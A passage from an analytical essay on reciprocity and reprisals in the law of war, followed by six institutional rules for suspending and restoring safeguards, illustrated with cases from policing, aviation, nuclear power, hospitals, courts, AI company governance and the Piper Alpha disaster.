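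Most armies have kept the emblem in law, but they don't always obey it, and many have abandoned restraint when their enemy did. When Morrow ranked eight subjects by compliance, treatment of the wounded came sixth. He also found only seven cases in which one side committed itself to treating the wounded humanely despite frequent major violations by the other.

### Does reciprocity threaten restraint or sustain it?

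In 2024 the ICRC warned that some warring parties were again treating their duties as dependent on the enemy's conduct, and called this a fallacy. The political scientist Bryan Peeler accepts that the law is unconditional, but argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that expectations of fair treatment still help make people obey it. For example, a government may treat prisoners well because it hopes the enemy will do the same, or because it hopes for recognition from allies and the public.

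In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), Peeler distinguishes immediate exchange, such as a prisoner swap, from the expectation that restraint will earn trust over time. He thinks the ban on reprisals redirects the instinct for reciprocity towards the second. Some evidence supports him. Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* gave qualified support to the idea that democracies may obey the laws of war when they expect the other side to do the same.

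Lawyers usually accept reprisals only as a way to make an enemy obey existing law. Francesco Romani, who studies the law of war in Geneva, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Changing the Paradigm to Rein in Retaliation in Armed Conflict* (2025) that armies also use them to punish, to restore equality and to show what conduct they will accept. He cites Hezbollah's warning that if Israeli strikes went on killing Lebanese civilians, it would fire on Israeli towns it had spared.

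Veronika Bílková, a lawyer in Prague, replies in the Lieber Institute's *Enforcement, Reciprocity, and the Elusive NIAC Dimension* that this describes what armies do but is a dangerous basis for law. If armies can negotiate standards by retaliating, the protection of civilians depends on a bargain between enemies. Romani denies that he is defending reprisals. In his closing post, the Lieber Institute's *Belligerent Reprisals Series*, he suggests that warring parties need other ways to settle what the rules require, such as wartime channels for discussing them.

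Peeler and Bílková largely answer different questions. Morrow's results support Peeler's claim that the enemy's conduct influences restraint, but they don't show that a legal right to retaliate would produce more restraint. A commander can hope that treating prisoners well will lead the enemy to do the same, and still have a duty to feed his prisoners if it doesn't.

### Six rules for other safeguards

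The hospital rule limits the loss of protection to one building, but it lets the attacker judge the evidence and doesn't specify who decides when protection returns. Rao and Breitegger ask what would convince the enemy that a hospital was purely medical again after fighters had repeatedly misused it. Rules in other fields fill some of these gaps, though each can fail.

One rule is to suspend a protection only in the case where it was abused. Police forces do this when they stop sending cars straight to a building with too many false alarms but still respond normally next door. The rule fails if whoever runs the protection defines the case too broadly. An army might treat a whole medical complex as a target because fighters use one storeroom. Similarly, an American helicopter brigade kept its transponders silent for an entire flight if any part of the flight was sensitive.

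**Exemptions can have an expiry date.** American airlines may fly with certain broken equipment on an approved list, but they usually have to repair it within 3, 10 or 120 days. Under the European Union's AI Act, a national authority may allow a high-risk AI system into use before the usual assessment is complete, but only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security, and for a limited period.

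Expiry dates achieve little if renewal is easy. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that let police search homes without a judge's approval. Parliament extended it six times. When it ended two years later, a new law had made versions of several emergency powers permanent.

**One rule is to record every override.** In an emergency, the operators of an American nuclear power station may depart from its safety rules if they must do so immediately to protect the public. A senior licensed operator must approve the decision, and the company must report it to the regulator within an hour.

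A log of overrides is much less useful if overrides are routine. In December 2017 a nurse at a hospital in Nashville overrode the controls on an electronic drug cabinet and took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The patient died. The cabinet had logged the override, but the nurse said staff were overriding it every day, so one more entry would hardly have stood out.

**The decision goes to someone who doesn't gain from it.** Police officers who want to search a home usually need a warrant from a judge, who gets no credit for solving the crime. But the judge may hear only the officers' side. A secret US court approved four FBI applications to monitor a former campaign adviser to Donald Trump, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them.

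Maon proposes that only the highest command may authorise action against a hospital. This has a different weakness, because a senior general also wants to win the battle. Similarly, Anthropic's board shares the company's commercial interests, so the company's independent trust is a more important check when Anthropic relies heavily on the risk from rivals to justify going ahead.

Some rules require evidence of abuse before they restrict anyone's use of a protection. Anyone with a claim can sue in the English courts, and a few people abuse this. The High Court can make such a person get permission before starting another case, but only if it is satisfied that he has sued habitually, persistently and without reasonable grounds. He can still sue if a judge thinks he has a real case, and everyone else can sue without this permission.

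This rule is weak if the keeper both supplies the evidence and judges it, as an army does when it keeps secret its intelligence about a hospital. OpenAI's competitor clause has the same weakness, because OpenAI itself confirms that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. Waiting for proof can also be dangerous when the abuse is real and fast.

**A named person is responsible for restoring the safeguard.** Widely used American fire codes require a building's owner to appoint an impairment coordinator for times when the sprinklers or fire alarm are out of service. The coordinator tags the system, arranges for someone to watch for fires if it will be off for long, and checks that it works before removing the tag. Naming a coordinator means people know whom to ask if an alarm is still off a week after a repair.

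A named person can't help if he can't reach the controls. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, staff switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual when divers were in the water, so the pumps would not suck them in. The pumps were still on manual when the platform exploded on 6 July 1988. Two men set out through the smoke to start them and never returned, and 167 people died in the disaster. An earlier audit had recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless divers were working near the intakes, which would have kept the safeguard on much more of the time.
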